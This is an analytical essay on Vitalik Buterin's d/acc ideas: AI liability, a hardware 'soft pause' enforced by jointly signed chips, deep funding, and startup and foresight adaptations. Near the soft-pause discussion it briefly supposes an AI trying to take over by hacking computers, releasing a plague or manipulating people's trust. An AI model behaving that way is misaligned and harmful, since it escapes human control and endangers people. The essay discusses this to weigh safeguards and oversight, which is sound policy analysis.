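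The first part of this argument is convincing, although a safeguard that stops most amateurs is still useful even if experts can get around it. The later steps are a prediction about where a policy might lead, and the institute has not gone as far as the argument predicts. In its 2025 statement, it asks that nobody build superintelligence, which is the opposite of helping one company win. Buterin himself praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute supports and which warns against concentrating power through AI.

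Others have made similar charges about companies and states. In June 2026 *open platforms beat power plays*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hold back potential competitors. It described the US government's temporary restrictions on exports of Anthropic's most capable models as an even greater show of power. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urges people to take Anthropic's warnings seriously without letting them become a cover for entrenching American laboratories. This is a sensible way to treat such warnings in general, because a company that profits from a safety rule may still be right about the danger. Its motive is a reason to have someone else check the claim.

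Buterin is open to some forms of international oversight. In late 2026 he listed it among the possible limits on concentrated control of AI, along with open access to models, widely distributed defenses and cryptographic checks, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). An agency that inspected everyone's data centers but had no superintelligence of its own would suit d/acc far better than MAGIC.

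## What did the 2025 restatement change?

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin admitted that his first essay had made only "vague appeals" against building risky superintelligence. He now asked which rules he would support if superintelligence might be a few years away. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, a worldwide "soft pause" in computing power. He also gave the program a more positive goal than survival and discussed how to fund it.

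| Subject | 2023 essay | 2025 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from delaying technology | Argued at length | Kept, in a few sentences |
| Defense without central control | The core idea | Kept |
| Merging with AI | Ends with minds copied onto computers | Kept, but without copied minds |
| Technology for a better life | A few loosely connected examples | Added: the survive-and-thrive axis |
| Restraining dangerous AI | No specific plan | Added: liability and the soft pause |
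| Paying for open technology | Barely discussed | Added: deep funding |
| Banning the most advanced AI research | Raised as a question | Dropped |
| Messages to eight audiences | A full list | Dropped |

The second essay leaves out the idea of a ban and puts the soft pause in its place, but Buterin does not say that he has changed his mind about one.

Buterin is gloomier about governments in the 2025 restatement than he was in 2023. In 2023 he had mixed feelings about military technology, because its value depends on who controls it. In 2025 he names militaries as the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence. He also thinks powerful people and countries pursue their own interests more openly than they used to. He sees one advantage in this, which is that ideals such as common humanity no longer belong to an old establishment, so a new coalition can take them up.

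### A year of progress

Buterin reports progress in most parts of his original map. Researchers advanced open-source vaccines that outsiders can check, and more people recognized the value of clean indoor air. Community Notes continued to do well, and prediction markets had a "breakout year". Zero-knowledge proofs appeared in government identity systems and social media. He also mentions open-source imaging tools for medicine and brain-computer interfaces, and a first d/acc event at an Ethereum conference.

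Buterin attaches no figures to this list, and some items are stronger than others. Community Notes is one of the stronger ones, since Meta announced two days after the essay appeared that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system. Prediction markets grew largely because people bet billions of dollars on the US presidential election. That growth did little to fix the weakness Buterin had pointed out in 2023, that few people bet on smaller events. Recognition of clean air is a change of opinion, which won't improve the air until people install filters. Buterin also concedes that the leading vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-aging medicines are still proprietary.

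He imagines a new virus in 2042 to show where the work could lead. Prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. A software update lets pocket air testers recognize the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because filters already clean the air around them. About 60 percent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months. In an earlier age, according to simulations, the disease could have been five times worse than Covid.

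An example with assumed numbers shows why the filters matter so much in this story. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and cleaner air cuts that to two. If 60 percent of people follow the advice and never infect anyone, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, it would be 5 × 0.4 = 2, and cases would keep doubling. But if the advice prevents only 70 percent of infections among those who follow it, the average is about 1.2 even with filters, and the disease keeps spreading until the vaccine arrives.

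### Survive and thrive

The first essay described a better future in its plan for merging with AI and its praise of tools such as pol.is, but Buterin thought these passages felt disconnected from the argument about defense. So he added an axis to his map that runs from "survive", for technologies that keep people safe, to "thrive", for those that make their lives better.

He argues that the two ends are closely related in every part of the map. Solar panels and batteries provide cheap, clean power for economic growth and keep a town running when the grid fails. Zero-knowledge proofs protect patients' privacy, which can make them more willing to share data with medical researchers. The company Openwater develops small, inexpensive imaging devices that could help treat blood clots and cancer and could also serve as brain-computer interfaces.

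His most speculative example is viral persistence, in which a virus stays in the body long after the first illness. It may cause Long Covid, and Buterin cites signs that it may also cause Alzheimer's disease. If so, he suggests, clearing viruses from every kind of tissue might be a key to stopping aging. Later evidence gives some support to the link with dementia. In a 2025 study in Nature, Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues compared older people in Wales who had just qualified for a shingles vaccine with people born slightly too early to get it. Vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. But the vaccine may have helped in some way other than by suppressing the virus, and dementia is only one part of aging.

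The connection between surviving and thriving helps with Nielsen's earlier concern that profit does not reward safety. A household that buys solar panels to cut its bills also gets some protection from blackouts, without having to be persuaded to pay for it. Defenses without an everyday use, such as a warehouse full of masks, still need funding from a government or a donor.

The new axis also makes d/acc less selective, since almost any useful invention helps people thrive, but fewer help defenders more than attackers. Buterin describes the overall aim as "empowerment", a word he takes from Europe's Pirate Parties. By this he means that people should be free from interference by other people, governments and "superintelligent bots", and should have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives.

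### If superintelligence is close

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if the world had 50 years to prepare, everyone could concentrate on building good things. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence is three years after that, people also have to slow down the dangerous work, even if that upsets powerful people.

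Buterin's first worry about the usual rules is that they tend to fit the technology of the moment too closely. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train, and for modified versions that cost over $10 million. Buterin did not think it threatened open source, because it covered only the most powerful models. But a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an excellent model that cost only $6 million to train. That figure was for the final training run, and the research behind it cost more. Newer models also used more of their computing power to answer questions, which a threshold based on training costs would miss.

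He also worries that governments exempt their own armies, and companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. He looks for measures that avoid both problems as far as possible.

### Who should pay for the damage?

Liability means that people can sue over harm done with AI. Courts start from the harm and do not have to predict what the next model will look like, so this approach should age better than a cost limit. Buterin considers four groups that might have to pay:

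- **Users** decide what to do with an AI. If they are liable, they have a reason to choose AI that keeps following their intentions, which he compares to a "mecha suit", a robot that a person wears and steers. They would avoid AI that acts on plans of its own.
- **Deployers** offer an AI as a service. They usually have more money than a user and can influence how safe the service is.
- **Developers** build the model. Buterin would ask more of those who keep control of it than of those who give it away, a principle he calls a "tax" on control.
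- **Owners of hacked equipment** would pay if an AI took over their machines and used them to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure the equipment it uses to make DNA.

Buterin prefers to make users liable for harm caused by AI, partly because developers who were liable for everything their customers did might keep their models closed, demand identity documents or block whole countries. One objection is that a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages. He replies that most of a developer's business comes from customers who can pay, and they will want products that do not get them sued. He still accepts that someone with enough money has to share the responsibility.

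Even a large company may not have enough money to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion does something that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the two losses, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Neither helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

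Holding the owners of hacked equipment liable is the idea closest to d/acc, because it would push every business to improve its defenses. It would also punish some victims of crime. A small clinic can install updates and back up its files, but it can't be expected to keep out a superhuman hacker. A court could excuse owners who took reasonable care, although that would weaken the pressure to do more. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, since fear of lawsuits can keep small inventors from trying anything.

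### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Governments could start by registering large AI machines and checking where they are. He also outlines a more advanced design:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in AI hardware made for industrial use, but not in consumer devices.
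2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a message that allows the hardware to run. At least one of them has no connection to any military.
3. Every machine checks for all three signatures. The message does not name particular machines, so nobody can authorize one without authorizing the rest.
4. If a signature is missing, all the machines stop.

Buterin expects the pause to be useful when an AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that could end in catastrophe. He argues that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid vaccines are a smaller example of this effect. Companies developed and tested the first ones in under a year, while the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years.

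Buterin targets hardware because AI has depended on computing power through several generations of methods. Cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fast fight against a runaway AI. His own example of DeepSeek complicates this, because if a company can train an excellent model for $6 million, a laboratory with a $100 million budget could lose 90 percent of its computing power and still have enough to train one like it. Buterin thinks computing power matters most in the early versions of a new kind of AI, before anyone has learned to build it cheaply. The soft pause therefore has to come early, when people are likely to disagree about whether the danger is real.

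A critic online called the plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult, but thought it easier than other kinds of pause. Governments would make the important decision, to require the chips, before the dangerous period began. A country that later wanted to cheat could not secretly turn its machines back on and would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months. This is a good answer about cheating during a pause, but it does not explain why rival governments would agree to the chips, or what would stop a country with its own chip factories from leaving them out.

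The plan also needs time to take effect, because existing machines have no such chip. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new industrial machine has the chip and nobody retires the old ones. The share without the chip would then halve each year, falling to 10 percent after about 3.3 years, when a 90 percent cut would become possible, and to 1 percent after about 6.6 years. By November 2026, Buterin was describing people who believed that AI able to destroy the world might be less than three years away. If they are right, even a 90 percent cut would require governments to replace or shut down many existing machines.

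Buterin still preferred this approach in December 2025, when US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (2025) reports his answer that, instead of slowing AI now, people should prepare a way to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute. A pause button would let people keep the benefits of AI until an emergency. But it works only after manufacturers have built it into most of the world's hardware, whereas a government can stop approving data centers immediately.

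### Does the soft pause break with decentralization?

Taken by itself, it does, because a few organizations could switch off most of the world's AI. Buterin gives several reasons why he thinks the danger is acceptable:

- The rule treats everyone equally. A law that orders companies to shut down can make an exception for the army, but the shared signature makes such exceptions hard to arrange.
- It leaves consumer devices alone, so nobody needs a kill switch in every laptop. Having to go online each week for a signature would annoy people enough to discourage governments from extending it.
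- Aiming for 90 to 99 percent, and not for everything, avoids harsh measures against small countries that refuse to take part.
- The button would do developers little harm until someone used it.

Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which restrict other countries' hardware on the assumption that one's own can be trusted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks this strategy could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of central control.

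Unlike MAGIC, the three bodies would gain no AI of their own, but they could still threaten to turn AI off. As hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, an organization with that power can demand a great deal in return for its signature. Since each of the three has a veto, controlling just one would be enough to make such demands.

Requiring only two signatures would reduce that danger, but it would also make a justified pause less likely. Suppose each body decides independently. In a real emergency, each has a 50 percent chance of refusing to sign, and in a normal year each has a 2 percent chance of refusing without good reason:

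| Rule for keeping machines on | Chance of a pause in an emergency | Chance of a needless pause in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| Any two must sign | 50% | 0.1% |

Buterin's version fits his priorities if failing to stop a superintelligence is far worse than an unnecessary shutdown. But he does not say who would choose the three bodies, or what they would have to do to end a pause. The essay's best protection against permanent control is that the button would become ineffective, because Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do within about five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

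Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, meant to give the rest of d/acc time to develop. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another. Cyber, biological and info defense each address one of those routes.

### What cryptocurrency offers

Buterin sees d/acc as extending cryptocurrency's values, such as resistance to censorship, to other technology, though much of d/acc has no direct connection with blockchains. Cryptocurrency projects also need many of the same tools, including verified software, secure hardware and voting systems that can withstand manipulation.

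He also thinks cryptocurrency users make good testers because they like new technology and often gather in communities where they have something at stake. Tools for group decisions need to be tested by groups. At Edge City, a gathering in Thailand inspired by Zuzalu, people tried Cursive, an app that found the interests they shared while keeping the rest private. It used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. As with Zupass, a tool that works at such a gathering may still fail with the general public.

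A company can charge high prices for a vaccine that only it can make, but supporters of d/acc want many people to be able to make it. Buterin admits that this commitment "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". Some projects that Balvi supports have built businesses on open-source work, while others will need continuing support as public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to charge for.

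Buterin takes two objections to public funding seriously. Governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning, and funders often reward projects that sound good or people they know. Quadratic funding reduces the need for a central planner, but it favors popular projects, so apps that everyone sees do well while a small piece of code that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing. Optimism, a blockchain project, instead asks a smaller group of experts to reward past work, but this makes personal connections to those experts more valuable.

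### How deep funding works

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to get around both problems. Jurors answer small questions, because people answer big ones badly. In one study, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the answer was about $80 each time. A deep funding juror might instead judge which of two code libraries contributed more to a particular wallet app, and by how much.

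Jurors can't compare everything, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the contributions. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), the jury checks a random sample, and the organizers combine the models in the proportions that best match the jury's answers. For example, if one model divides the credit between libraries X and Y 75 to 25, another divides it 50 to 50, and the jury says 60 to 40, a mixture of 40 percent of the first model and 60 percent of the second matches exactly, since 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60. With many questions, no mixture will match every answer, so the organizers look for the closest fit.

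Each project then passes part of its money to the projects it depends on. If the wallet receives $100,000 and half its value comes from the two libraries, X gets $30,000 and Y gets $20,000. If a third of X's value comes from an obscure library called Z, X passes on $10,000. Z's author gets paid without having to campaign or even be known to the jurors who judged the wallet.

Early tests support some of this design. kronosapiens (2025) analyzed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors in an experiment with a $200,000 prize pool from Buterin. Agreement was 89 percent when the two projects were very different but only 63 percent when they were similar. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the method is better at separating important projects from minor ones than at dividing money between close rivals. Longer thinking did not improve jurors' decisions, although Buterin had argued that jurors with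 few questions could think longer and give better answers.

In late 2025, expert judges made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Forty-five projects form only 990 possible pairs, so people could almost have done the work without AI. AI would be far more useful with 5,000 projects, which form about 12.5 million pairs. *Deep Funding* describes a later move from a contest between models toward a prediction market. Traders in that market can bet on their estimates, which also gives them a reason to influence the jurors.

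All of this concerns software, where a program's code lists the other programs it uses. Vaccines and air filters have no such list, so someone would have to work out how much a laboratory method from twenty years earlier contributed to a vaccine before jurors could compare anything.

### Can the culture last?

A sympathetic reader who replied to Buterin in March 2025 doubted that d/acc could sustain itself. The reader argued that it depends on inventors who choose to build only technology that meets its tests, and on a community that admires them for it. Future generations would have to keep the same attitude. Religions, markets and democracy have survived for centuries, but creating a culture that lasts so long is extremely difficult. Because people in 2200 may abandon d/acc if it puts them at a disadvantage, the reader would rather leave them good incentives than rely on customs.

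The 2025 essay partly answers this objection, because liability and deep funding are incentives. But these incentives also need a supportive culture, since legislators can repeal a liability law and donors can lose interest. Technologies that also help people thrive are more durable. People will keep buying batteries for their own convenience, for example, even if nobody remembers the theory behind d/acc.

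The reader also suspected that attackers have a natural advantage, since it is easier to blow something up than to keep it in order. People have often stayed safe by threatening to strike back rather than by blocking attacks. Vaccines and encryption are exceptions, but rapid growth in AI could upset the balance if a small lead in intelligence brings a large lead in weapons.

Large groups may also have a lasting advantage, because they can build everything that small groups can and more. Rooftop solar panels decentralize the supply of power, but making them takes mines, factories and a long supply chain. A village with its own panels can manage without a power company for decades, but it will need those factories again when the panels wear out.

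## What have startup and foresight communities made of d/acc?

D/acc has no headquarters, members or official projects, so its meaning in practice depends on who adopts the name. Since 2024, an Ethereum conference, a nonprofit, a research group and a startup investor have adopted it. They all care about protection, but they differ in how much they share Buterin's distrust of central power.

### Why the label travels

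Near the end of his 2023 essay, Buterin tells eight groups how d/acc fits what they already believe. The middle column below summarizes what he offers each group. The last column lists what each would have to accept in return, inferred from the rest of his program.

| Group | What Buterin offers | What they would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| e/acc supporters | A more selective form of acceleration | Some technologies should wait |
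| Effective altruists | Differential technology development with more stress on liberal and democratic values | Less reliance on central control |
| Libertarians | A pragmatic techno-libertarianism | Some government intervention |
| Pluralists, who follow the economist Glen Weyl | Room for tools that help people cooperate democratically | Much of the work is about defense |
| Public health advocates | A long-term vision and common ground with "tech people" | Less reliance on mandates |
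| Blockchain supporters | A newer story than hyperinflation and banks | Blockchains are one tool among many |
| Solarpunks | Intention and collective action | Rapid technological growth |
| Lunarpunks, who put privacy first | Defense of privacy and freedom | Privacy tools that try to exclude criminals |

Some of these groups had recently been allies. In 80,000 Hours' *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), Wiblin complained that another podcast had portrayed effective altruists as people who hate technology. Buterin found this extraordinary, because as recently as 2020 effective altruists and the future e/acc supporters had been "totally on the same team".

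Wiblin thought the disagreement was narrow because almost everyone involved wants the same technologies eventually and disputes only whether one has to come first to make another safe. Buterin gave a reason to think it goes deeper. He argued that a company could make trillions of dollars from an AI one step short of the kind that kills everyone, so only a very powerful global authority could enforce a pause. Other factions would then try to seize that authority for their own purposes. He supports genetically enhancing human intelligence, for example, and a faction could use the authority to ban it. An effective altruist who wants such an authority and a libertarian who fears it can both like d/acc only as long as nobody proposes creating one.

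Within two days of the essay's publication, Nielsen noticed that the name d/acc mattered. He observed that all the visions that survive have had good labels, but that they also tend to gather tribes, which are often bad for clear thinking. He sees d/acc, e/acc and effective altruism as versions of technocratic capitalism, in which technology is done to people, however much they benefit from it. He exempts Buterin from part of this criticism, but the list of eight groups Buterin addresses gives it some support. Most of those groups already have a theory about technology, and the list leaves out the teachers, tenants and factory workers whose air would be filtered.

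### A day at Devcon

Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers, devoted a full day to d/acc in November 2024. Topics included cryptographic security, pandemics, longevity, brain technology and decentralized AI.

One speaker was the economist Eli Dourado, who had commented on a draft of the 2023 essay. Dourado (2024), in *The political economy of d/acc*, argued that economic history is full of public goods that private parties provided. He suggested that people who want to reduce AI risks without central control should study how earlier generations solved the same kind of problem.

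Lighthouses are the classic example. Any ship can use the light whether or not its owner pays, so economists long assumed that only a government would provide it. But private owners ran many English lighthouses in the eighteenth century and collected tolls when ships came into port. They still needed the state, which gave them the right to charge.

The AI industry has something like ports, because a few companies rent out much of the computing power that large models need. These companies could add a small charge to every bill and spend it on safety research. But this would give them more influence over AI, and d/acc is supposed to prevent that kind of concentration. It also wouldn't work for many other protections, since nobody can charge everyone who avoids catching a disease. Balvi provides a public good privately in another way, with money from a donor who doesn't need to be repaid.

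The day ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's half-hour *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Robin Hanson is an economist who helped develop prediction markets and has long doubted that AI will suddenly take over the world. His presence suggests that people could take part without sharing Buterin's fears about superintelligence.

Buterin was delighted that people from very different fields seemed to enjoy learning about one another's work. He contrasted this with the long operas he had to watch at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. He thought bringing them together was enough to show the value of d/acc.

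That is generous, since he was judging an event built around his own idea, and the audience had already chosen to attend an Ethereum conference. A harder test would be whether the specialists went on to build something together. A good candidate is the system in his story about a pandemic in 2042, where thousands of people share readings from their air testers so that others can avoid risky restaurants, and cryptography makes the data harder to misuse. Biologists and cryptographers would have to work together to build it.

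### Foresight's picture of 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler once chaired, has funded research on AI security, cryptography and brain-computer interfaces, all of which appear in Buterin's program. In 2025 it also tried to describe what a d/acc world would look like. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* presented two scenarios that run to 2035 as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

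Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts. Petrini and Erkers say that people often mentioned d/acc but that it had remained abstract. Buterin, Weyl and Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin contributed to the d/acc scenario. So did Soham Sankaran of PopVax, a vaccine developer that Balvi has supported, and Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, from which Buterin distanced himself in 2026.

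In the d/acc scenario, neighborhoods have solar panels and batteries but stay connected to the main grid. They make money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. If the grid fails, they disconnect and run on their own power. Local farms in shipping containers add to the food supply without replacing large farms. The most successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to become independent of it. The scenario applies Buterin's idea that technologies for surviving and thriving often go together.

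Foresight invited objections and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments on the forecasting site Metaculus. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' worth of power. Suppose a battery costs $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts ten years. If it fills and empties every day, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers about 3,650 kilowatt-hours over the battery's life, at about 5 cents each. To get through a five-day blackout, a neighborhood would need extra batteries that it might use only once a year. Each kilowatt-hour of that extra capacity would deliver only ten kilowatt-hours over its life, at $20 each. Trading electricity can therefore pay for a few hours of backup, but not for a week.

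The same reader objected that container farms are very inefficient if they use artificial light. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Even if lamps and plants turned 2 percent of the electricity into edible energy, feeding one person would take about 116 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly four times what an average American household uses. Such farms can supply fresh salad but would be a poor choice in an emergency that also cut off the power.

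Petrini and Erkers's scenario also has a political weakness, which they acknowledge. Rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days, while poor ones stay exposed. This inequality fits poorly with the democratic part of d/acc. Decentralization makes it harder to fix, because separate neighborhoods can't spread the cost of reliable power across everyone as a national grid can.

The companion scenario is about "Tool AI", powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act by themselves. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred this kind of future, at least in the near term. The forum reader was surprised, because only one of 39 people in a forum survey had voted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary arrangement that would keep other options open.

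Buterin wants something similar, since his path toward merging with AI begins with tools instead of independent agents. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Erkers discussed how the two scenarios could be combined. Tools that people control would suit a decentralized society well, but a society with many independent developers has no obvious way to stop one of them from building an agent.

### Critical d/acc

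While Foresight tried to make d/acc concrete, a smaller project, the d/acc research group, set out to examine its components. The group's *Introduction* describes this work, which it calls "critical d/acc", as an open investigation that anyone can join through the messaging app Telegram. The group places Buterin's essay among movements such as transhumanism and xenofeminism, a feminist movement that embraces technology. It also connects the interest in these movements around 2022 and 2023 to the arrival of ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been a leading donor to effective altruism.

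The group is confident that questioning d/acc will strengthen it, which encourages criticism but also assumes part of the outcome. If someone showed that easy defense often protects tyrants, for example, d/acc's supporters might need to give up a claim. The project will be most useful if the group is willing to find that some of d/acc's central claims are wrong.

### The startup version

The best-known adaptation is a program from London for companies that build defensive technology. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, announced it on May 20, 2024. He had advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the 2023 international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Afterward he asked himself what he could do about AI in the private sector.

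In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) recommended Buterin's essay and spelled his own version "def/acc". He argued that people can respond to a dangerous technology either by banning or regulating it ("blunt the spear") or by building better protection ("strengthen the shield"). He called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", because it helps regardless of one's views on regulation.

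Clifford was looking for companies that could deal with questions such as these:

- How can the world cope with millions or billions of capable AI agents?
- What will governments need against terrorists who have much stronger hacking tools?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality when much of what they read is hostile or false?
- How can people keep control of their lives when AI is powerful?
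- How can the world prevent, detect or limit the next pandemic?

Most of these questions would fit in Buterin's essay, and Clifford even suggests "Community notes for everything". But he does not mention decentralization or democracy in the announcement. Someone could answer his second question with a secret system that lets a government read everyone's messages, which might stop terrorists. Clifford's definition of def/acc would not exclude such a system, but Buterin's would.

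Entrepreneur First usually invests in people before they have a company or even a co-founder. It pays their living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a partner and an idea, and in return it gets the option to invest. 80,000 Hours advertised the program as offering $250,000 of investment, but most founders would get it only if Entrepreneur First chose to back them. Clifford also planned to accept a very small number of existing teams, which would be funded at the start.

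The $250,000 came in two halves. The first $125,000 bought 8 percent of the company, which valued it at about $1.56 million. The second bought a SAFE, a contract that turns into shares when the company later raises money. Its "most favored nation" clause let the investor claim any better terms the company gave to later SAFE holders. If those terms valued the company at $5 million, the second half would buy another 2.5 percent.

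Clifford recruited advisers including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND. Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, also agreed to take part. Microsoft became the program's exclusive cloud partner and offered startups up to $350,000 in credits. These connections could help a new business, but they came largely from governments and large technology companies. A startup that builds its product on one company's cloud also takes on the kind of dependence that Buterin wants to reduce.

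Clifford later described the program as being for founders who want to make a future with powerful AI go well, a narrower aim than the original one of protecting people from threats ranging from pandemics to nuclear war. It is hard to tell what the program achieved. Clifford lists companies that Entrepreneur First has funded over the years, but doesn't identify those from the def/acc program. Two of them would suit Buterin: Aztec, which works on private transactions for Ethereum, and Gensyn, which connects computers with different owners to train AI. But Entrepreneur First backed both before def/acc existed.

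The startup model also affects which defenses people build. A company needs customers, and people will pay more readily to protect their own computers from hackers than to clean the air that strangers breathe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin complained that governments had let vaccine programs stall and neglected air filtering after people grew tired of Covid. He estimated that many useful projects needed no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money. If Entrepreneur First had put the full $250,000 into 20 companies, it would have spent $5 million, a thousandth of that. Startups can find a promising design, but a government or a very large donor would usually have to pay to install it everywhere.

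Profit creates a second problem. Buterin warns that when the leading projects in a field are proprietary, people lose trust in them and start thinking about beating their rivals. He would rather they worry about whether protective technology will arrive before superintelligence. Unlike Balvi, which had an open-source rule, Clifford had a reason to accept secrecy, because his investors needed companies that could grow valuable.

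### Has "defense" come to mean weapons?

There is little evidence that investors have turned defensive acceleration into a name for military technology, though one might expect them to, since armies are among the few customers that buy protection in bulk. Clifford praised missile defense in his announcement and wrote that a book he had read about nuclear war would have ended quickly and happily if the missile defenses had been better. But he added that def/acc "isn't (just)" about the military, and most of his questions concern other dangers.

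His firm, Entrepreneur First, does have military ties. It organized the *El Segundo Defense Tech Hackathon* in California with the venture capital firm 8VC and Apollo Defense. Young engineers there worked on problems from the US Department of Defense, including stopping hostile drones and electronic warfare, and the organizers promised the resources to develop solutions for the battlefield. This shows that Entrepreneur First was interested in weapons, but not that it thought of them as def/acc.

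Andreessen's firm, a16z, was more clearly enthusiastic about the military. On November 15, 2023, one of its investors gave a speech, which the firm republished, arguing that the Pentagon needed to buy from startups more quickly. The speech can't be an interpretation of d/acc, because Buterin didn't introduce d/acc until 12 days later. His essay was partly a reaction to this sort of enthusiasm, which he associated with e/acc.

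Buterin wrote in 2023 that he felt "particularly ambivalent" about military technology. He readily saw the good in American technology that went straight to the defense of Ukraine, but he asked whether an e/acc supporter had to be an "America maximalist", who bets on both the government's morals and the country's continued success. America might stay strong but behave badly, or behave well but fall behind a country that had copied its weapons.

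In the 2024 interview, he gave the best example against his own caution when he noted that Ukraine, with almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He could see the appeal of technology that made every island impossible to attack. But the drones that sank ships were defensive only because an invaded country was using them, and an invader could use the same drones to blockade a port. Buterin's 2025 standard is stricter, since he wants tools that are naturally more effective for protecting than for destroying.

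### Testing an interceptor drone

A weapon that shoots down other weapons is more likely to meet that standard. In February 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund owned by members of the alliance, co-led a €30 million investment in TYTAN, a German company that makes interceptor drones. According to NIF (2026), Ukrainian forces regularly face hundreds of Shahed attack drones a day, and sometimes more than 500 in one night. TYTAN had confirmed orders from Ukraine.

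The case for counting the interceptor as defensive begins with its cost. Suppose an attacker launches 500 drones that cost $35,000 each, or $17.5 million in total. A large air defense missile can cost about $4 million, so firing one at every drone would cost $2 billion. The attacker could win by exhausting the defender's budget. Now suppose that an interceptor costs $10,000 and hits its target half the time, and that the defender sends another whenever one misses:

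| Maximum attempts per drone | Average cost of interceptors | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 250 |
| 2 | $7.5 million | 125 |
| 4 | $9.4 million | 31 |

With four attempts, the defender stops about 94 percent of the attack for roughly half the attacker's spending. These prices and hit rates are only assumptions, but they show how a cheap interceptor could shift the advantage from attack to defense. The interceptor would also protect power stations and apartment buildings, whose occupants can't wait for a more decentralized design.

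The advantage might not last. Adding 500 decoys at $5,000 each would cost the attacker another $2.5 million and a defender who couldn't tell them from real drones another $9.4 million. The interceptor can also help an aggressor, since Russia could use an equally good one to protect the refineries and airfields that support its invasion. And engineers could adapt some of the same guidance software to chase trucks or people.

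The interceptor does less well on decentralization. An army can spread many small interceptors among local units, so losing one site matters less than losing a large missile battery. But the army still decides who gets them, and TYTAN works with established arms manufacturers. A town could not count on its own supply if the government objected. Few people would want to fix this by letting anyone buy an autonomous weapon, so more decentralization would not necessarily be better.

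The democratic value of interceptors depends on who buys them. Voters in most NATO countries can replace the governments that order them, but the technology does not prevent a dictator from using them. Buterin's fear of robot armies applies only weakly to interceptors, because a machine that attacks other machines does not replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A system that acts without human approval could still mistake a civilian aircraft for a target.

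The interceptor also does well on the fourth test, whether people should speed it up ahead of other technologies. Cheap attack drones already exist in large numbers, so delaying the defense would not prevent the threat. The interceptor is a good example of def/acc and a partial example of d/acc. Buterin could support sending it to Ukraine without accepting that every weapon his own side builds is defensive.

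### What each version keeps

| Version | What it keeps | What it drops or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Devcon's d/acc day | All four meanings, across many fields | Reach beyond people who already like Ethereum |
| Foresight's scenario | Local resilience and shared decisions | Full self-sufficiency |
| Critical d/acc | Open argument about what the categories mean | A plan for building anything |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc | Defense, and protective technology first | An explicit commitment to decentralization and democracy |
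| National defense technology | Protection of one's own country | Doubt about whether the strongest power will stay good |

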